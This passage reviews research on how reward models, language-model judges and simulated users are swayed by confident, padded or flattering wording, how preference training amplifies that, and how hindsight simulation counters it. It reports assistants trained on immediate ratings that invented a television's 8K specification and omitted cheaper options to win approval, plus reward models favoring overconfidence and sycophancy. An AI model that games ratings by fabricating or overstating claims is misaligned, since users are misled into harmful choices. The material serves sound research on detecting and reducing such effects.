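The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of results, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will fall short of the most extreme results, since part of each is luck. Someone deciding whether to trust a forecast needs the relationship in the other direction:

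average rise in the result per unit of prediction = R² / slope

R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common, and the slope is the average rise in the prediction per unit rise in the actual result. Dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, so each additional standard deviation it predicted corresponded to only about 0.8 standard deviations in the actual result. For the other four models, the figure was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure, the predictions were too extreme for both failures and successes.

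### Attractive proposals after someone carries them out

People who judge a proposal before anyone has tried it can be badly misled. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending about 100 hours on average and writing a short paper. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Expert reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and other experts scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

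| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 to 1.98 points. The human ideas' scores barely changed on three measures and fell by 0.63 overall. The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before execution and lower on every measure afterwards, although with 43 projects that final difference could be chance.

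The reviewers' comments suggest a cause. Before execution, many reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one wrote that a paper would be worth accepting if the experiments succeeded. They rated how good success would be without accounting for how likely it was. A judge rating the damp-wall advice for helpfulness could make the same mistake by scoring it as if it would dry the wall.

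Six of the AI ideas had included studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited by a plan to consult native speakers of several languages. Removing these six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

All the reviewers were people, so the study shows that attractive proposals can mislead human experts, but a language model might be more or less vulnerable. The researchers also didn't vary the wording, so ambitious content may account for the whole effect. Wen and colleagues appear to have used the same projects to test their trained model on 33 unpublished pairs, and it picked the winner in 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model is harder to mislead.

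### Forecasts that depend on the user

Once a research team has agreed to test an idea, there is no doubt that the team will act on it. The result of personal advice also depends on what users tell the assistant and what they do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of a patient's symptoms and were asked to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name possible causes. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

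| Who answered | Right level of care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the full description | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Real users consulting the models | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

Simulated users outscored real ones by at least 13 percentage points on the level of care and 26 on conditions. A case's simulated score only weakly predicted its real score for the level of care and did not predict it at all for conditions. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

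In a sample of 30 conversations with real users, 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their answers. One participant justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But the researchers did not vary the models' confidence, and they checked the answers against doctors' judgments of invented cases, not against anyone's later health.

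Wording can strongly affect whether people follow advice, and some simulators fail to reproduce this. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used results from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which people saw only the beginning of an assistant's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and three small models chose to rely on the answer, averaging Wang and Hu's figures over five subjects, from algebra to law.

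| | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |

People's reliance fell by 77 points between strong and weak certainty, much more than in the studies where people read complete answers, probably because these participants had little information besides the wording. Of the small models, Phi relied on nearly everything and the other two on very little. In a separate test of larger models, the best still differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 points. These are older open models, so current ones may do better. Still, one of the small models could badly misestimate adherence to both the hedged and the assertive paint advice, even with a perfect estimate of whether paint works.

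Simulated users can also be too receptive to pressure. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had a language model write the customer's next message at points in 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, then compared its messages with what the real customers did. Purchase records showed who eventually bought. The simulated messages matched those of buyers well but made people who never bought seem too interested. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45 percent of real ones. A pushy message would therefore look more effective in simulation than it is.

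*Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 comparison of simulated and real users, found that simulated users overestimated an assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

### Training a forecaster of personal advice

Training on recorded outcomes can teach a model to ignore wording that does not predict success. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 painted walls, in which assertive and hedged recommendations worked equally often. A model that forecasts better results for assertive advice will make larger errors on these records, and training will shrink the gap between its forecasts for the two styles. Training a reward model on people's choices does not make this correction if those people preferred assertive text. A prompted judge is not corrected either, because it applies associations it learned earlier and receives no data on how the walls turned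 out.

The correction works only for cues that vary in the records. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues used uniform summaries, which gave their models almost no information about tone. Those models might therefore still respond to a confident claim like "Sealing paint will fix this" much as they did before training. Both teams ran their robustness tests on trained models, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from training.

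There is good evidence that knowing past results improves forecasts in general. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted the results of more than 2,600 recorded AI experiments. Giving them knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predictions and results by 0.27, and could help more than switching models.

Fewer such records exist for personal advice, because its results are slow and often unclear. They also depend more on who acts on the advice. Advice about money or weight loss can help one person and harm another. By contrast, when Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 research ideas, the results were almost identical for 58 of the ideas.

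Forecasts of experiments on people are a closer match to predictions about advice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), models read the plans of economic studies, most of them randomized trials, and predicted effects that the researchers published later. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple forecast based on the average effect in other papers. The newest models' forecasts were close to the right size on average, so language models don't always exaggerate effects as GPT-4 did for earlier survey experiments. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer plans, probably because those plans described the studies more fully. However, these forecasts concern averages over many people, and the plans are technical documents rather than advice to a user.

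*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later reported following its advice, but their well-being showed no lasting gain over that of people who had a casual conversation instead. A forecaster would have learned to predict success in most of these cases if it were trained on whether people followed the advice, but almost no benefit if it were trained on their later well-being.

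## Training on immediate ratings and on simulated outcomes

If a judge slightly favors assertive advice, a developer who only reads its scores gets a slightly wrong ranking of assistants. Training on those scores does more damage, because the assistant learns to write more of whatever scores well. Researchers still train assistants on ratings given immediately after an answer. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants learned from a rating given after each turn of a conversation by either a separate judge model or the model that played the user. Neither kind of rating accounted for what happened after the user acted on the answer.

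### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, one better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. They stated in the prompt that the scale ran from 0 to 10, and drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores at random from 0 to 3.

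When both texts were the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number, for both the better and the worse answers. When the researchers put low numbers on the better answers and high numbers on the worse ones, the models chose the worse answers much more often than without numbers.

A stated confidence number affects what an answer claims as well as how it sounds. An answer that ends in "Confidence: 9" makes a stronger claim than one that ends in "Confidence: 2", as with the financial advisers in Price and Stone's experiment. A reader could reasonably prefer the stronger claim when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the low number is more useful because it gives the user some warning, but the reward models still preferred the high number. The reward-model experiment did not compare "will fix this" with "I think this could fix it", so it is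 only indirect evidence about assertive prose.

Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants before and after preference training. One was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses a reward model's scores. The other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The assistants used much of the scale when rating their confidence on multiple-choice questions before this training, but mostly gave scores near the top afterwards.

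Preference training changes many things at once, so this comparison does not prove that the reward model caused the overconfidence. The researchers' own training runs are better evidence. Ordinary PPO generally raised the assistant's accuracy but made its stated confidence match that accuracy less closely. When they kept the same training prompts but replaced the reward model with one that preferred low confidence on worse answers, the match improved.

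### Lists, length, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five other preferences in four reward models and three language-model judges. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so a preference for machine-polished text could not explain their results, although it could explain those of Tripathi and colleagues. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority choice as the standard.

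The models chose the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer version in 60.1 percent. People liked lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The language-model judges favored flattery much more than people did, choosing the version that agreed with the user's opinion in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people.

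Some of these rewrites changed the substance. The vague version of an answer about exercise replaced an explanation of how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes with general statements about health and well-being. In the published example for length, the original answer is that regular exercise is good for the heart, and the longer version specifies at least 30 minutes a day. Someone could act differently on those two answers, so a judge of outcomes could be right to score them differently. The example for lists changes only the format, by numbering three benefits that the original already named.

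The four reward models were all trained on the same preference data, so the researchers looked there for the source of the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

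Jargon may have done slightly better in the original data because people who know a subject use its terms, and their answers are also better in other ways. A reward model trained only on which answer won cannot easily separate the terms from the knowledge. It can then give a higher score to a rewrite that adds jargon without improving the answer.

Very little data may be enough to create such a preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that reward models developed a substantial preference for certain formats when biased examples made up less than 1 percent of otherwise balanced training data. Assistants trained with those reward models then learned to use the formats to score higher, especially when they kept writing new answers during training, as in PPO.

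### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Their main theorems also apply to any other measurable feature of an answer.

Training usually rewards high scores and penalizes the assistant for moving far from its original behavior. Let β stand for the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If assertive answers score d points higher than hedged answers of the same quality, it follows that:

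odds of an assertive answer after training = odds before × e^(βd)

Suppose raters choose the assertive paint advice over the hedged version 55 times in 100. In the standard reward model, this corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points. If the original assistant wrote assertively half the time, the trained one would do so at these rates:

| β | Share of answers that are assertive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
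| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. With strong enough training, wording they only slightly favored appears in almost every answer and no longer helps readers tell good advice from bad. The calculation also holds when answers differ in quality, as long as quality is unrelated to wording.

A developer can get a similar effect without any training by having the assistant write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If four answers differ only in wording and half of all answers are assertive, the selected answer is assertive 94 percent of the time, because a hedged answer is selected only when all four are hedged. The size of the score gap between assertive and hedged wording makes no difference, since the method uses only the ranking. If the answers also differ in quality, a small gap in favor of assertive wording will decide fewer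 selections.

The growth in assertive answers also depends on how common they were before training. If only 1 percent of the assistant's answers were assertive, training with β at 10 would raise the share to about 7 percent in this example. Shapira and colleagues show that a habit can spread under strong training even when answers with it score lower on average, provided that a few of them score extremely high. Training with a reward model that usually scores careful advice higher could therefore still make an assistant more assertive.

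Their experiments confirmed that reward gaps in favor of agreement are common and that the gap predicts which way an assistant's behavior drifts. They did not measure confident wording. The formula would apply equally to a judge that predicts outcomes. If assertive wording raises the judge's forecasts, training on those forecasts will multiply the odds of assertive wording.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

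Liang and colleagues designed hindsight simulation to stop an assistant from earning reward by raising expectations. They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. The foresight value is the utility that an evaluator expects, given what the evaluator believes after reading the assistant's answer. The hindsight value is the utility that the user in fact receives over some later period, with distant gains and losses counting for less. Since nobody knows the real outcome during training, their method uses an expected hindsight value, which averages over what a simulator believes about the world:

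foresight value = sum over possible situations of (evaluator's probability × user's expected utility)

expected hindsight value = sum over possible situations of (simulator's probability × user's expected utility)

In the damp wall example, the leak has either stopped or is continuing. The user's expected utility in each case depends on whether they paint, which the message can influence, so both values account for whether the user follows the advice. The values differ in whose beliefs about the leak they use, and the assistant's text can change the evaluator's beliefs.

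In the earlier example with sealing paint, half of users follow the hedged message and 80 percent follow the assertive one. An evaluator swayed by the assertive wording values that message at +0.32 and the hedged one at −0.10, so training on foresight would favor the assertive message. A simulator unaffected by the wording gives the assertive message its true value of −0.16. Training on hindsight would therefore favor the hedged message, because fewer users would follow advice that leaves them worse off on average.

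Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator does not have to be accurate, because if its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's text, the assistant cannot increase its reward by making them worse. That is right, but the assistant can still increase its reward by exploiting an existing mistake. A simulator that always gives paint a 60 percent chance of success values following the advice at +0.2, so it scores the hedged message +0.10 and the assertive one +0.16. Training would then favor assertive wording because it persuades more people to follow advice that the simulator overrates.

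The theorem in the paper concerns a different matter, which is how far ahead the simulation has to run. It assumes an evaluator who is more likely to prefer an outcome the more utility it brings. Stopping the simulation after N steps can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor, γ, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and +1 at each step, the largest possible error is 18 if the simulation includes no later steps, 6.3 if it includes ten and 0.09 if it includes fifty. In the painted wall example, a simulation that ends after a week would show a clean white surface and miss the blisters. The theorem does not cover whether the simulated outcomes are accurate or whether the assistant's wording can affect them.

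### The shopping task

In the main experiment, a simulated customer at an online shop has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can choose among three products or buy nothing. The customer cannot see whether a product has the feature and has to ask the assistant, whose list of specifications sometimes omits it. In some cases the customer also wants the cheapest suitable product.

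Utility depends on what the customer buys:

| Result | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys a product with the feature, price not a priority | +1 |
| Buys a product with the feature, price a priority | Lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid |

In one example, the specifications list 8K resolution for two televisions, priced at $1,860 and $1,438. A customer who wants the cheaper one but buys the more expensive one gets a utility of 0.77.

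Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model than the assistants, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and then chose which shop had given better service. With immediate feedback, it compared the service before learning whether its purchase met the requirement, and with partial hindsight it did so afterwards. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each assistant, used 10,000 for training and tested the trained assistants on 1,200 further cases. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with the customer's satisfaction rating converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

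| Training method | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Simulated outcome, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback led to nearly perfect ratings but very poor purchases. Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. PPO led to worse purchases than DPO, which fits the finding in *From Lists to Emojis* that assistants exploit a preference more when they keep writing new answers during training.

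The assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to make things up. In the case with the two 8K televisions, one of these assistants told the customer that a third model, priced at $1,010, also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. That model's specifications did not give the resolution. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

Partial hindsight also misses some bad advice, because customers learn only about the product they bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, and the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and never found out about the other, so the omission lowered the assistant's rating little, if at all. Advice about damp could go wrong in the same way. If an expensive treatment works, the user will be satisfied,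 and a simulation of that outcome will not show that clearing a gutter would have been enough.

### The study with people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Ten participants used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

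| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have seen no real difference between the two assistants, because the difference appeared only once people knew what they had bought.

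Although 200 people took part, the researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the evidence about the assistants comes from far fewer conversations. Everyone in a scenario who asked the same assistant the same question read the same reply. The reported significance levels are therefore too strong, because they treat the participants as independent. Still, the assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the other assistant in none, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

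The simulated customer was a good stand-in for people in this task. In a separate check with 30 people for each of ten scenarios, the model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. It matched people far better than the simulated users in Wang and Hu's or Chen's studies did. The model and the people probably had little room to disagree, because the customer had one stated requirement and the assistant claimed to meet it.

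In July 2026, Liang and colleagues published a later version of the paper, which adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. It also tests the trained assistants on other benchmarks. The damage from immediate feedback extended beyond shopping. On questions about whether an answer contains invented information, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before training, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback and 58 percent after training on simulated outcomes.

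None of these experiments varied style. The assistants differed mainly in whether their claims about products were true or complete. The results are good evidence that training on simulated outcomes discourages false claims that can be checked against a product list, but they do not show what happens when an assistant states the same facts more or less confidently.

### Whether the simulator sees the advice

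Hindsight simulation protects against persuasive wording only if the wording cannot change the simulated result of a given action. Liang and colleagues note that a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They print the prompts for the customer's decision, rating and choice of shop, but none for simulating the outcome, so it is unclear how strictly they applied this condition.

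The assistant's tone probably mattered little in the shopping task, because the specifications determine whether the television a customer bought has 8K resolution. When the assistant's own model served as the simulator, utility fell only from +0.18 to +0.12, so the method still works with a weaker simulator when the facts are available. But nobody tested a simulator that has to work out the facts from the assistant's answer.

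Wording could still affect the reward in another way. The evaluator receives the conversation as well as the outcome, and chooses which shop gave the more satisfactory service. If both shops sold the customer a suitable television at the same price, the outcomes are equal and the evaluator can compare only the conversations. Training on such choices could lead a reward model to score assertive text higher, even though the simulator never received that text. In the shopping task, a developer could avoid this by using the utility scale as the reward.

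Most personal advice has no specification sheet. Suppose the simulator is told only that a user has a damp patch on a wall and has brushed on two coats of sealing paint. Whether the wall dries depends on whether the leak has stopped, and the assistant's answer may be the only text that mentions the leak. If the assistant writes "the leak has definitely stopped" and the simulator treats this as true, the assistant has influenced the simulated outcome just as it would have influenced a human evaluator's prediction.

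In the earlier example, a stronger belief in this claim raised the forecast of a dry wall from 40 to 65 percent, which raises the value of painting from −0.2 to +0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1. In the training formula with β at 5, this increase of 0.5 multiplies the odds of making the claim by about 12. An assistant that made the claim in half of its answers would end up making it in 92 percent of them, even if it had no information about the leak.

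Leaving the answer out of the simulator's input is often impractical. The input has to describe what the user did, and if the user followed a plan with several steps and a fallback, only the answer describes that plan. The answer may also contain facts needed for a good forecast. The user's question often can't replace it, because users tend to leave out important details, as many did in Bean and colleagues' study.

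A developer could pass on only the instructions, as the first step of Robinson and colleagues' harness does. That removes most of the tone, but a careless summary such as "paint the wall now that the leak has stopped" would still include the claim that the leak has stopped. A developer could also write hidden facts for every training case, such as whether the gutter leaks, and give them to the simulator but not the assistant. The shopping task did much the same, except that the assistant could see the facts too. For damp walls, a builder could probably say what paint would do in each case. It is harder to write down the facts that determine whether someone should leave a job or a marriage, and a simulator that has to fill them in may base them on how sure the assistant sounded.

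### Outcomes from programs and records

Some related methods avoid the problem because something other than a language model supplies the outcome. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. When an agent in ALFWorld takes an apple from a cabinet, the game returns a line confirming it, and the method rescores the agent's original response with that line in context. A program determines whether the apple has moved, so persuasive wording cannot change the result. No such program exists for most of the advice people ask for.

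Records of behavior are another source. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which one learned model predicts whether a user will open an item and another predicts what the user will do afterwards. Like the sum for the damp wall, this structure has a probability that the user acts and a value for what follows. But the system's goal is to keep users coming back, which is a poor measure of advice because a user who returned three times about a wall that was still wet would count as a success.

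## Tests of ways to reduce the influence of wording

Researchers have tried to reduce the influence of wording by changing the text that a language-model judge reads, the question it is asked, the judge itself, or the score afterwards. They have tested these remedies mostly on grades and on choices between answers. None of them checked whether a remedy makes hedged and assertive versions of the same advice get the same forecast. In the two closest tests, Robinson and colleagues' trust harness estimated the value of an action without the adviser's message, and Zhang and colleagues had models recommend for or against an action and rate its risk.

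### Rewriting the text in one style

One way to reduce the influence of wording is to have a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge reads it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Language models wrote each complaint in 36 styles, imitating people who differed in age, location, education and social class, with instructions to keep the facts. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the complainant should get nothing (0), a remedy other than money (1) or money (2).

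Complaints in a college-educated style scored 0.031 higher on average than the same complaints in a high-school style. Rewriting them all again in one neutral, polite style reduced this gap to 0.002, and reduced the gap between high and low social class from 0.024 to 0.003. Changes to the facts, such as adding a documented bank error, still affected GPT-4o-mini's scores almost exactly as much as before.

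For Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible remedy, the rewrite reversed the gaps for age and education instead of removing them. It also did little for individual complaints. Decisions on two versions of the same complaint differed by 0.147 on average before the rewrite and 0.138 after it, a drop that could be due to chance. Priest's explanation is that the standard version is just another wording, to which the judge is equally sensitive. Averaging decisions over three standard styles lowered the figure to 0.120, but this took three rewrites and three decisions per complaint, and an average of three decisions would vary less anyway.

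Priest told the rewriting model to preserve how certain each claim was. The test therefore covers vocabulary, grammar and politeness, but not the difference between "I think" and "definitely". A rewrite that also removes that difference might work equally well, but the experiment did not test this.

A uniform style can also reduce a judge's preference for its own writing. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another model rewrote both answers in each pair, and Llama-3.1-8B's score for self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent. But rewriting can't fix a judge's errors about the content, such as a forecast that paint will stop a leak. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) put 72 student math solutions into a standard format after a judge's marks for them had been far off, and the new marks were still far off for 89 percent of them.

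### Hedges that a rewrite has to keep

A developer can go further and reduce the advice to the recommended action, but this can remove conditions that look like hedges. For example, a careless summary would shorten "Sealing paint should work, but only use it if the leak has stopped" to "use sealing paint".

In the earlier example, the leak has stopped behind 40 percent of walls. Paint works 70 percent of the time on those walls and 20 percent of the time on the rest. A dry wall is worth +1, a failure −1 and not painting 0. If the assistant advises painting only once the leak has stopped, and users can tell whether it has, 40 percent of them will paint, at an average value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The advice is then worth 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.16 per user. If a summary of the advice leaves out the condition, everyone who follows the summary paints, and the average value is −0.2. A judge that read only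 the summary would predict harm, which is correct for the summary but wrong for the advice the assistant gave.

Automatic checks for such changes are imperfect. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare rewrites with the originals. Each caught at least 98 percent of edits that deliberately strengthened or weakened a complaint. In 6.5 percent of the standard-style rewrites, at least one model reported a change that could affect the remedy, but both did so in only 0.2 percent. They also often disagreed about the 36-style versions, where changes in certainty were among the most common they reported. For advice, a developer would do better to check a sample by hand.

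### Asking for evidence before a verdict

Scoring answers separately is the simplest change to the question. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, rewrites reversed far fewer preferences when the judge scored answers separately, although separate scores can miss small differences in quality. For forecasts, asking for each probability separately also shows how far apart the two are.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a more elaborate procedure called Proof-Before-Preference:

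1. The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
2. The notes become final, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up, and the total determines the verdict.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary prompt and with one that listed the same four criteria without requiring notes first. The table gives the range across the paper's five small judges, which compared equivalent summaries.

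| Prompt | Ties between equivalent summaries | Shift toward an assertive summary | Shift toward a padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost none | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Criteria only | 71–84% | 8–14 points | 9–14 points |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

The judges were more susceptible to both cues when the prompt listed criteria than when they were given the ordinary prompt. The paper suggests that they gave extra credit for an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. A developer who wants forecasts should therefore choose criteria that are relevant to the outcome, such as whether the advice deals with the source of the water.

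Ties were the right verdict for these summaries, but a judge that declares ties too readily will miss real differences, so the procedure needs a test on answers of unequal quality. The paper gives no margins of error. It also doesn't measure how much computation the procedure uses, which must be higher because the judge writes more and works in stages.

### Reasoning, rubrics and swapped order

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including an ordinary prompt. In one, the judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The combined method added a list of criteria to this reasoning and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs, and how strongly it preferred answers padded without new facts, on the earlier scale from −1 to +1.

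| Judge | Agreement: ordinary | Agreement: reasoning | Agreement: combined | Padding: ordinary | Padding: reasoning | Padding: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
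| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The combined method clearly improved agreement with people for Claude and Gemini Flash. But four of the five judges favored padding more with this method than with the ordinary prompt. Each padding score comes from only 50 pairs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Even so, higher agreement evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller style effect.

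Reasoning only partly reduced the preference for formatted answers, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro. Under the combined method, the scores were +0.73 and +0.74, close to the original ones. Reasoning also reduced the share of the 400 pairs that Claude declared ties from 24 percent to 4 percent, while people had declared ties in 24 percent. Fewer ties would not help when a judge compares two wordings of the same paint advice, because those should tie.

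The combined method makes two calls for each comparison, which together cost about $0.001 with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude. It can also discard correct verdicts, because it counts a comparison as a tie when the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. This lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent on a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy on the same set from 74 to 87 percent.

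### Warning the judge

Warning judges about a misleading cue is easy and can make them more accurate. Yin and colleagues told judges which cue might mislead them, then had them compare a correct answer without the cue to a wrong answer with it. When the wrong answers had invented references, the warning raised accuracy from 79 to 91 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71 to 83 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and from 51 to 75 percent for Gemma 4 26B. When the wrong answers had assertive wording, accuracy rose from about 92 or 93 percent to 96 percent for the two open models and stayed at 99 percent for Claude.

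Warnings did not help with length or formatting. Gemma's accuracy on padded answers was 76 percent without a warning and 75 percent with one. When Gemma reviewed its first verdict for bias and then judged again, its accuracy rose to 92 percent. This review needs extra calls to the model. For invented references, it also worked less well than a warning.

These gains may overstate the benefit, because the cue was always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored perfectly, but it would do badly on right answers that cite real sources. A fair test needs citations on both right and wrong answers. A warning also doesn't specify how much the judge should correct, and in OptimismBench the warning about optimism had no clear benefit.

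### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the effect of stating a probability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. In the first, they instructed three models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. In the second, which they call probability canonicalization, they put both probabilities in the prompt, as in "The probability that the wall will dry is 60 percent, and the probability that it will not is 40 percent."

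| Prompt | Recommendations that changed | Increase in risk rating when the user mentions failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% | 0.36 points |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 points |
| With both probabilities | 6.7% | −0.01 points |

The method nearly guarantees the result in the third row, because the prompts are the same once both versions of the question contain the same sentence about the odds. The remaining 6.7 percent is about how often the models give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. The result shows that removing a difference from the text is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, but not that the models became better at interpreting probabilities.

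The method adds only a sentence to the prompt, but someone has to know the probability. If the judge has to supply it, a developer could ask the judge for the chances of a dry wall and a damp wall in the same answer and require them to add up to 100%. The two figures would then be consistent, but both could still be wrong.

### Judges that reason or train on altered answers

Some models have a mode in which they reason at length before answering, without a special prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with this mode on and off. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model (4 billion parameters) from 79 to 90 percent and used 1.8 times as much computation. Giving the model seven worked examples instead of having it reason raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much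 computation.

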